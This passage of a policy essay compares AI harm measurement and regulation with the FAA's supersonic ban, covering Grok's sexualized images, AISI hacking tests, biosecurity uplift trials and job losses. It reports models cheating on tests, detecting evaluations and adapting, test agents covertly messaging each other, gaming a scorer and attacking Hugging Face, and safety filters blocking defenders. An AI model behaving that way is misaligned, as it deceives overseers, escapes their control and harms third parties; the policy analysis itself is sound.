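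Sampling error barely affects the larger estimate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 of the 20,000 images, and in a sample that large, chance would shift the estimated total by only about 30,000 either way. Classification errors matter more when the thing counted is rare. The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated from them that there were more than 23,000 overall. If its model had wrongly flagged 1 percent of the sample, it would have added 200 false cases to about 100 real ones, so the researchers checked every image of a child by hand. Even with those checks, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

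Neither count measured consent, and the lack of consent is what makes these images a harm. The center counted any picture of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. That would include a picture a woman made by asking Grok to show her in a bikini. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's log of AI incidents, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. Most of them may have been, but the center's method could not show that.

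The number of images also differs from the number of victims. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which at its peak hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. Nobody seems to have estimated how many people appeared in Grok's images, so the image count is like a count of the sonic booms over Oklahoma City without the number of people who lived there.

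Tracing the images to a system was easy at first, because Grok posted them under its own name, but it became harder once X acted. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the following week it said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing. These restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could make images in private. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the research group AI Forensics later checked the website and found it could still produce sexual images. A count of public posts would therefore have overstated the improvement.

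Outside researchers also need access to the data, whereas the FAA could record sonic booms from the ground without an airline's permission. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Musk had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

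For this harm, at least, people have proposed a tolerable level. X says it has "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, and few people would argue for a higher number, since the person in the picture has not consented. A limit of zero avoids the question the FAA could not settle in 1970, which was how much annoyance some people may impose on others. But zero is still hard to enforce. If a filter had blocked 999 of every 1,000 of the 1.8 million images in the Times's estimate, 1,800 would have got through, which helps explain why the EU's ban on such tools requires general image generators to have adequate safeguards instead of perfect ones.

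### Cyberattacks

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its hardest test yet of whether AI models can break into a company's computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network (a "cyber range") with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network but no login details, and told it to take control of the part that held the company's research.

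| Model (all from OpenAI) | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The measure is therefore the share of attempts that succeed, along with their time and cost. Twelve runs are few, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than once in twenty tries. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months building the network and that its chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer. Once every new model passes a test, regulators can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, so the institute will have to keep building harder tests.

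AISI's own account of the limits is long. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with them.
- The network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
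- The network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that most organizations accumulate.
- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected computers without first breaking into the ones meant to stand in their way.

Some of these probably made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. Others may have made it harder, since old equipment and careless employees give attackers openings that Zero Energy lacked. AISI also said a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Because some of these errors make the result too high and others make it too low, adding a fixed margin cannot correct it for real conditions.

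OpenAI's safety framework, as the company describes it, sets a threshold for this ability. It rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. However, the threshold describes what a model can do and does not specify how many attacks would be tolerable.

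Tracing works in the simulation because AISI knows which model it is running. A hacked company usually sees missing data or locked files, which may look the same whether a person or a model wrote the attack code. OpenAI could connect July's attack on Hugging Face to its own agents because it was running them. A developer can also search its records for a customer who asked for help with an attack, but victims cannot, and they may not know which developer to ask.

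### Tested ability and harm done

AISI measured what a model can do, which is more like measuring an aircraft's speed than its sonic boom on the ground. A developer can test a model before release, but the damage depends on who uses it, whether its safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves.

A model with the same test result can cause very different amounts of harm depending on how much criminals use it. Suppose, to take invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into well-protected networks and 1 percent succeed, which means ten break-ins. A new model raises the success rate to 10 percent when it is used. If criminals use it in every attempt, there will be 90 more break-ins a year. If they use it in one attempt in ten, there will be nine more, and if they never use it, the number won't change.

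Attackers may well not use AI to find unknown flaws. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), a security analyst's newsletter, finds clear evidence that criminals use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. But it finds little sign that they commonly use AI to find unknown flaws, probably because years-old flaws still earn them enough money. Sanabria wrote in September, before AISI's test, and expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job for them.

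A test of ability is a worse proxy for harm than the Mach number in one respect. The FAA's speed limit forbade some harmless flights but allowed no harmful ones, whereas no test of a model has a score below which every use is harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet it might still write a convincing phishing message or exploit an old software flaw at a badly run hospital. A limit on tested ability could therefore ban harmless uses of a strong model and also permit harmful uses of a weak one.

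Ability tests are still useful as warnings. After AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses. Organizations can do that without knowing how many attacks will come.

### Help with biological weapons

Researchers try to estimate the harm from AI-assisted attacks before any occur by measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available to them. They give one group AI and the other only the internet, and compare the results.

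*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the best overall estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the beginners' chances by about a quarter, more than doubled them, or had an effect anywhere in between.

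The trial was too small to support a limit. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about seven times in ten. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed more than 600 participants, about four times as many as they had.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer. Beginners worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, spending up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Results from experts using only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. The AI models working alone often did better than the beginners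 using them, so uplift could rise as people learn to use the same model better.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found one cause of the difference between the studies in the participants' conversations with the chatbots. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including the wrong materials and method for one step, while a 2026 model gave the right advice. The more obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply in text. But *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection. That argument rests on the scientists' own experience, and only a new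 trial with current models could show whether better advice leads to more success in the lab.

The trial's models were more than a year old when the reanalysis appeared. Concorde's boom was the same in 1990 as in 1976, so the FAA could have relied on an old survey of it, but a trial of AI can be out of date before it is published. Developers partly avoid this problem with quicker tests, but these measure the harm less directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which GPT-6.2 Astra predicted the results of unpublished experiments, and another in which it worked through laboratory procedures in simulation, using harmless organisms.

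No regulator seems to have said how much uplift is acceptable. The answer depends on what people are being helped to do and, for something like making a dangerous virus, on how many people want to do it and how many already could. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. In some cases, investigators who caught an attacker might trace the AI's role through conversations on a computer or in the developer's records, but by then it would be too late for a limit to prevent the attack.

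### Lost jobs

Economists can measure employment far more precisely than anyone can measure uplift, but they struggle to show why it changes. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

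The measure combines payroll records, which show who has a job, with a score that estimates how much of each occupation's work AI could do or already does. Several prominent studies look for a correlation between the two, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. The 19 percent is therefore a gap between two groups, not a count of people who lost their jobs to AI. The gap would also widen if less exposed industries, such as health care, hired more young people while software firms hired as before.

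Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead of AI for the first version of the results in 2025, although the Stanford researchers had adjusted for other economic shocks. Any hiring freeze hurts young people most because they are looking for their first job, so the absence of a gap among experienced workers does not settle the dispute. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. The British finding makes a purely American cause less likely, but the starting date counts against the AI explanation because ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it, which fits AI's growing use but also fits any other continuing trend.

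GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), a summary from a trade body, reports that American employment has grown about 6 percent since late 2022, including in the most exposed occupations. The overall growth and the gap among the young can both be real, so a regulator asked to limit job losses from AI would have to decide which of the two measures to base the limit on.

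Even a firm finding that AI reduces hiring would not show who was responsible for a particular person's unemployment. A graduate whom nobody hires cannot know which company would have hired them without AI, or which model did the work instead. Governments also seldom treat losing a job to a better or cheaper competitor as a harm to forbid, and nobody seems to have proposed a tolerable number of such losses. The state can, however, pay unemployment benefits without establishing whether AI caused the job loss.

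### How a measure can be gamed

A rule based on a measurement gives the people it regulates a reason to get a better reading without reducing the harm. Under the FAA's proposed limit, aircraft designers could lower a boom's peak pressure instead of its loudness, and operators could fly more carefully over the test microphones than they usually do.

AI developers would have more room to game a test. They could train a model to refuse the specific requests in a known test while still answering similar ones, or choose the conditions of the test. In a list of its recent work, AISI reports that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability. Supporting software also affects results. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the American contractor Booz Allen in which only Anthropic's Claude Mythos broke into a live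 network. Adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between the models. A model that seemed safe in the basic test could therefore be dangerous when used with that software.

Models can distort test results even when the developer hasn't told them to. AISI has found models cheating in all its tests of cyber ability, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI says this of its own models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Because models may then behave as the testers hope, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in use.

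A regulator can make its tests harder to game by keeping the questions secret, changing them often and trying hard to draw out a model's full abilities. These measures cost money and make the rule less predictable for developers, who would have to build a model before learning whether it complied, like the applicants for supersonic permits in 1973.

### Are imperfect measures good enough?

Regulators rarely have perfect measures, and waiting for them can be a mistake. The FAA limited the noise of ordinary jets in 1969 without establishing what level people near airports would accept. Its proposed overpressure limit will probably protect people even though overpressure is the wrong quantity to measure. On this view, a count of sexual images that is wrong by a factor of two, or a hacking test without defenders, is still much better than nothing.

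This argument works well for sexual images. The two estimates of Grok's output differ by a factor of less than two, and a regulator could have concluded from either that X's safeguards had failed. No plausible error would have changed that conclusion. A regulator could require a company to test its image tool against a fixed set of requests, publish the failure rate and reduce it each year, without knowing the exact number of victims.

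A very low limit is harder to justify for AI's abilities in hacking and biology than for supersonic flight. The FAA could choose one because almost nobody was waiting to fly supersonically over land. But the abilities that help a criminal break into a network also help a company find its own weaknesses, and advice on growing cells is useful to students. A threshold low enough to be safe despite errors in the tests would take useful tools away from many people. Test results are easier to defend as a reason to investigate further, require stronger safeguards or check who is asking than as a limit on what anyone may use.

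Better measurement of AI's effect on jobs would help governments decide how much to spend on training and benefits, but it would not give them anything to enforce against a particular company.

### Which AI harm is most like a boom?

The table lists the four harms from most to least like the boom.

| Harm | Unit | Instrument | Tolerable level proposed | Tracing to a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
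| Sonic boom, for comparison | Psf at the surface | Microphone | 0.11 psf | Radar and schedules |
| Sexual images | Images, or people shown in them | Sampling, AI classifiers and checks by hand | Zero | Easy for public posts, hard for private tools |
| Cyberattacks | Share of test attacks that succeed | Simulated network | None for attacks, only a threshold for ability | Possible from the developer's records |
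| Biological weapons | Uplift | Randomized trial | None | Possible after an attack |
| Lost jobs | Employment gap between groups | Payroll records and exposure scores | None | Not possible for a single job |

Sexual images come first because researchers can count the harm itself and the system that made the image is often known. Cyberattacks come next. Real attacks happen often enough to count, so a regulator could in time compare test results with actual break-ins, much as NASA compares predicted sonic booms with microphone recordings.

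Biological weapons rank above lost jobs because a limit has to bind someone. An uplift trial can show how much a particular model adds to a beginner's chances, and a regulator can take that result to the model's developer. The payroll studies identify no company to which a regulator could take the 19 percent figure. On measurement alone, lost jobs would rank higher, since payroll records describe what happened to real people while uplift trials describe what might happen.

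## Can limits on use stop harms that arise before use or cannot be undone?

A supersonic aircraft makes no boom while parked, its boom in flight is brief, and radar can detect the few aircraft able to make one. AI fits this pattern less well. A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, people can run copies of some models unobserved, and some harms researchers fear would be permanent.

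### An attack during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. Within a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

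Nobody had ordered the attack. Many of the agents had tasks with no solution, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), puts more weight on a search for answers. Either way, the attack gained the agents nothing, because the scorer never made the check they were trying to get around.

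According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several company credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it hosts for the public. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says its own security alert on 19 July led it to the cause the next day, but California's attorney general says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. By both accounts, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company about a week before OpenAI knew.

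METR's findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was left out. OpenAI's own account agrees with METR's on the main facts.

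OpenAI had built the model behind most of the attack for research and did not intend to release it, so a rule aimed at customers would not have applied. The FAA's rule also covered test flights, which needed a permit and had to keep their booms inside the test area. Many AI laws regulate use only once a model is released or sold. The recitals of the EU AI Act, for example, exclude product testing before a model reaches the market. Part of the gap that the July attack exposed therefore comes from how lawmakers define use, and they could close that part by counting any running of a powerful model as a use.

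A test area for AI would still be harder to enforce than one for aircraft. Engineers can calculate how far a sonic boom spreads, but AI software, unlike a boom of any strength, can search for a way out. A sealed computing environment holds only if the software inside cannot find a flaw in it, and OpenAI was testing that skill.

### Inside the company

A model may also be more dangerous inside the company than after release. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. It later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A rule that begins at release therefore covers the model only in its safer form.

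Companies also use unreleased models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes systems that can read a developer's private code and launch training runs, often in versions that comply with any request. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. This work produces none of the signs that regulators usually rely on, such as user complaints, press coverage or outside tests. People under a flight path hear a sonic boom, but outsiders may not learn of a failure inside an AI company until it harms one of them.

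Kwon and Casper compared how several laws and bills treated internal use as of January 2026. The EU's AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes most internal work, but nobody had tested that reading. A US federal bill would have had no way to penalize a developer for a system that never left the company. Laws in California and New York go further, requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of their internal use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter, though not the underlying test results. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. Both laws require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word.

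California sued OpenAI over the attack in November under older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. Public nuisance law has long covered noise that disturbs a neighborhood, so the state is treating the attack much as it might treat a sonic boom. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It argues that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across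 all the major AI companies, which supports OpenAI's reply but does not make the companies any less responsible for the harm.

Lawsuits come after the damage, but METR tried a preventive approach in early 2026 with a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR (2026) considers repeating such company-wide assessments much more promising than examining one model at its release. However, the companies took part voluntarily, and a regulator would need legal powers to assess an unwilling one.

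### Theft, copying and borders

Like a parked aircraft, a model that nobody is running does no harm, but it is far easier to steal. Stealing a Concorde would have required a runway, fuel and a trained crew, and British Airways would have noticed the loss, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so its owner may not notice. A ban on harmful uses legally applies to the thief, but nobody is watching what the thief does. The developer has to protect the model before anyone uses it, and a rule requiring that protection regulates possession rather than use. After the July attack, in which agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, the company said it was tightening access to its models' parameters.

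Anyone can download an open-weight model without having to steal it. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts, but a developer can do none of this with copies that people have downloaded, and it cannot recall them. The FAA could watch 14 Concordes, but nobody knows how many copies of a popular open-weight model exist or what their owners have changed.

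A victim may learn little about the model behind an attack. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, yet when it published its first account it could not tell which model had attacked it, or even whether that model was open-weight. Monitoring users also hindered the defense. Hugging Face first sent the attack records to leading commercial models for analysis, but safety filters that could not distinguish defenders from attackers blocked the requests. The company finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Any rule that restricted open-weight models would have to account for the loss of this defensive use.

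OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its agents soon. If that happens, monitoring the users of a few leading services would delay misuse but not prevent it.

Borders add to the problem, because someone in one country can use a computer in a second to attack a company in a third. The FAA could regulate foreign airlines because they needed American airports, and the EU can similarly regulate foreign companies that want to sell AI there, but a criminal group doesn't seek such permission. AI Impacts points out that American law often reaches people abroad, as when federal prosecutors tried the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, who had moved his business to the Bahamas. Such prosecutions require a known suspect and a government willing to hand him over. AI Impacts also argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread.

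### When there may be no second attempt

A noise regulator can set a limit and tighten it if too many people complain. Regulators can take the same approach to many AI harms, and so far the July attack seems to be one of them. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, and OpenAI paused some training, required closer monitoring and published an account of its mistakes.

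The case for acting earlier is that a worse failure might leave nobody able to correct it. There would be no way to withdraw a released virus or an AI system beyond human control as the FAA can withdraw a permit. The July attack did limited damage, which may suggest that small failures will come first and give warning. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". One of METR's investigators agreed in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it "might be the last one we get". The history of supersonic flight can't show whether small failures will come first, because no sonic boom could have caused a catastrophe.

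*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might cause lasting harm.

1. Every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.
2. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, or when.
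3. Each year without a disaster makes people somewhat more confident that there will be none.
4. If a disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, which is larger the better the technology has become. Most of the results assume that this damage exceeds the value of what the sector produces, so the sector should switch back. Some sectors cannot.
5. A sector should therefore switch to the new technology only when the extra output this year is worth more than the expected cost of getting stuck.

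In the simplest version, sectors differ only in how much damage they risk. Let A be a sector's yearly output with the old technology and B its output with the new one. The sector should switch when

B − A > p × [A ÷ (r − g) + (d − 1) × B ÷ (r − h)]

Here p is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck, and d is the yearly damage as a multiple of B. The discount rate, r, is how much less people value output for each year they wait for it, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of the old and new technologies. The bracket is the stuck sector's total loss from then on.

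Acemoglu and Lensman give an example that starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. After 30 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 5 percent, and the new technology produces 20 percent more than the old. A sector where the damage would be twice the output should switch, because the expected loss is about 18 percent of a year's output, which is less than the gain. If the damage would be three times the output, the expected loss rises to 29 percent, so the sector should wait.

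Putting their numbers into the formula gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start very slowly and speed up later. Surprisingly, the faster a technology improves, the more slowly it should eventually spread. A better technology does more damage in a disaster, and if it is growing quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of their value. When the possible damage is smaller than the output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

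Private firms would adopt a new technology too soon, because they ignore the part of the damage that falls on others. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order, since disinformation made with AI, for example, could harm democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. A different tax for each sector would correct both errors, but the government would need to know the damage in each one. A single tax on every sector would slow adoption without changing its order. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a simpler policy that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars high-risk ones until a set date. They show that some version of it is better than leaving firms alone, as long as firms ignore some of the damage in every sector.

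That policy restricts use, so the possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to impose limits on use early and lift them slowly, and does not by itself rule them out. The result depends heavily on how often sectors get stuck. With the slower-growing technology, if one sector in twenty were stuck instead of one in two, the recommended policy under the same formula would reach almost complete adoption after about 15 years instead of more than 40.

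Two of the model's assumptions also don't fit the cases described here. The first is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. The FAA waited half a century for data that nobody could easily collect while the supersonic ban was in force, which suggests that restricting use can slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favor experiments in a few sectors. The second assumption is that the technology does damage only in sectors that have adopted it, though it keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it. The model therefore leaves out harms such as a laboratory test that injures an outsider. It is also a poor fit for a catastrophe that kills people everywhere, because it counts only damage to adopters and values that damage as lost output.

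### Is it better to limit development?

Defenders of limits on use can reply that most harms still happen only when someone does something with a model. Even in the July attack, the agents caused harm only because OpenAI was running them with access to its network. A rule covering tests and internal work would apply to that case. It would not stop someone who steals a model or a criminal who uses an open-weight one, but governments still rely on criminal law even though such people ignore it.

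Others would strengthen the defenses of potential targets, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for phishing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based monitoring and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Better defenses also work against attackers whom no regulator can identify. But the people at risk have to pay for them, much as if the FAA had allowed supersonic flights and left people on the ground to soundproof their own homes. In July, acting at the source would have taken less effort. OpenAI later found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems if it had been running on the tests.

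A limit on development could prevent harms that rules on use would come too late to stop, but it would also block good uses. Even brief voluntary pauses have burdened companies. OpenAI said its pause came at "significant cost", and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Such pauses also depend on the company's goodwill. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs pacing that outsiders can predict and verify.

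A single country would also hesitate to slow its own companies while others continued. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai relays the argument that a meaningful slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, to accept the same conditions. The blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support work on tools for such an agreement, though they did not ask for a slowdown now. AI Impacts is more hopeful that limits on development could work, because only a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, and large training runs are expensive and easy to track.

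Limits on development depend on measurements too, and tests of ability are imperfect. Testing can itself cause harm, as in the July attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing what its models could do and which safeguards they needed. A rule that required more tests of dangerous abilities would create more chances for this kind of accident unless it also required containment.

### What happens when a ban ends?

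If a ban holds back a technology while the things it depends on keep improving, progress might jump when the ban ends. People who worry about a pause in AI development call this stored-up potential an overhang. Chips would get better during a pause, and afterward companies could immediately train much more powerful models, before people had a chance to get used to the steps in between.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for overhang in several hundred graphs, drawn from 135 entries in a database of technology costs and 21 case studies. Overhang would appear as steady progress, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back toward the old trend. Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds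 rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced the suspension with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people. Investment might return quickly after the ban ends, but skilled people would take longer. And if the banned product accounted for much of the demand for a component, that component improves more slowly.

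Supersonic flight fits these explanations. Military engineers kept building supersonic aircraft and engines throughout the ban, yet when the FAA made its proposal in 2026, only two manufacturers were developing supersonic passenger aircraft. The agency planned to replace the speed limit with a strict limit on the sonic boom. The case is only a partial test, because the ban has not ended and aircraft take many years to develop.

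The study is also weaker evidence about AI than its many graphs suggest. Few of the technologies in it were banned and later allowed again, so it shows little about what happens after a repeal. Data on the cost of alcohol before and after Prohibition would have been a good test, but they do not seem to exist. AI is also one of the main sources of demand for advanced chips, so a worldwide pause would probably slow chip development, but a pause in one country might barely affect it.

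AI Impacts studied pauses in development, but a ban on one use of AI would usually leave development alone. The supersonic ban deprived the industry of money for development because flying over land was much of what a buyer would have paid for. A general AI model would still earn money from thousands of other uses. If Illinois repealed its ban on AI therapy, companies could offer it almost immediately, using models they had improved in the meantime for other customers. Patients and therapists would have to adjust to a much better system than the one the state had banned. The models' abilities would not have improved suddenly, and other states' experience would give some warning, but a nationwide ban would remove that source of evidence.

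## How would an AI rule built on this model be written?

A regulator who wanted to limit one use of AI the way the FAA limited supersonic flight would have to make eight drafting decisions. The FAA made some of them carefully in 1973 and skipped others.

| Decision | What the FAA did in 1973 |
|---|---|
| Name the harm | Named sonic booms that reach the ground |
| Limit the harm itself or a proxy | Limited a proxy, the aircraft's speed |
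| Set the level | Chose Mach 1, below which there is no boom |
| Approve a way of showing compliance | Relied on the Mach number, but gave operators seeking an exception no method for measuring a boom |
| Require a way of keeping to the limit in operation | Relied on cockpit instruments |
| Provide test permits | Did so, but only for test areas |
| Cover harm sent in from abroad | Left it out until 1978 |
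| Fix a review date and pay for the data | Left both out |

Companies rarely used the permits. The FAA's *Special Flight Authorizations for Supersonic Aircraft* (2019) says the agency had expected 20 applications a year but had received only a handful of inquiries. The rule referred to a "designated test area", and companies kept asking where these areas were, but the FAA had never designated any. The few applicants that obtained permits used military ranges that already had environmental studies. In 45 years nobody had applied under the provision for boom-free flights outside a test area, and the FAA asked whether to delete it.

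### Means, results or management

Before setting a limit, the drafter must decide what kind of rule to write. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds by the stage of a company's work they control. A rule on means prescribes equipment or steps. A rule on results sets a performance standard. A rule on management makes the company study its own hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct failures. American meat and poultry plants have worked under a management rule since the late 1990s. Each plant must find the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit at each one, and record what it does when it exceeds the limit.

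Which kind works best depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result and how similar the companies are:

| | Companies alike, technology stable | Companies varied or changing fast |
|---|---|---|
| Result cheap to measure | Means or results | Results |
| Result costly to measure | Means | Management |

The 1973 rule fits the lower left cell. The FAA could not reliably predict or monitor booms, but all supersonic aircraft made them in the same way, so it limited speed. Its 2026 proposal is a rule on results with some management added, because operators would also have to show how they would stay within the limit on ordinary flights.

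In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) place AI in the lower right cell because people use one general model for thousands of purposes, developers keep changing it, and the harms have little in common. A self-driving car may hit a pedestrian, a social media feed may recommend material about suicide, and hiring software may prefer men. Fixed rules can also backfire. If a law barred developers from using data on race, their software could still infer race from zip codes, and the developers would find it harder to check for discrimination. Coglianese and Crum would instead require companies to list foreseeable failures, test for them, keep monitoring their systems after release, and open their records to auditors. They cite studies linking such rules to reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness.

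Under a management rule, if the regulator does not say how much harm is acceptable, each company decides for itself, and the public may not learn what it decided. A company can also write a good plan and ignore it. Massachusetts required firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out the plans.

Coglianese and Crum accept fixed requirements where the task or the risk is narrow. AI-assisted car brakes could have to pass the same test as other brakes, and a law could require a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to someone who asks how to hurt themselves. That exception is important because the supersonic model suits only narrow, named uses. Their argument against a single limit for all AI is convincing, but it is weak when applied to a limit on sexual images of real people, because the regulator can name the forbidden output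 and count it.

### Limited tests before approval

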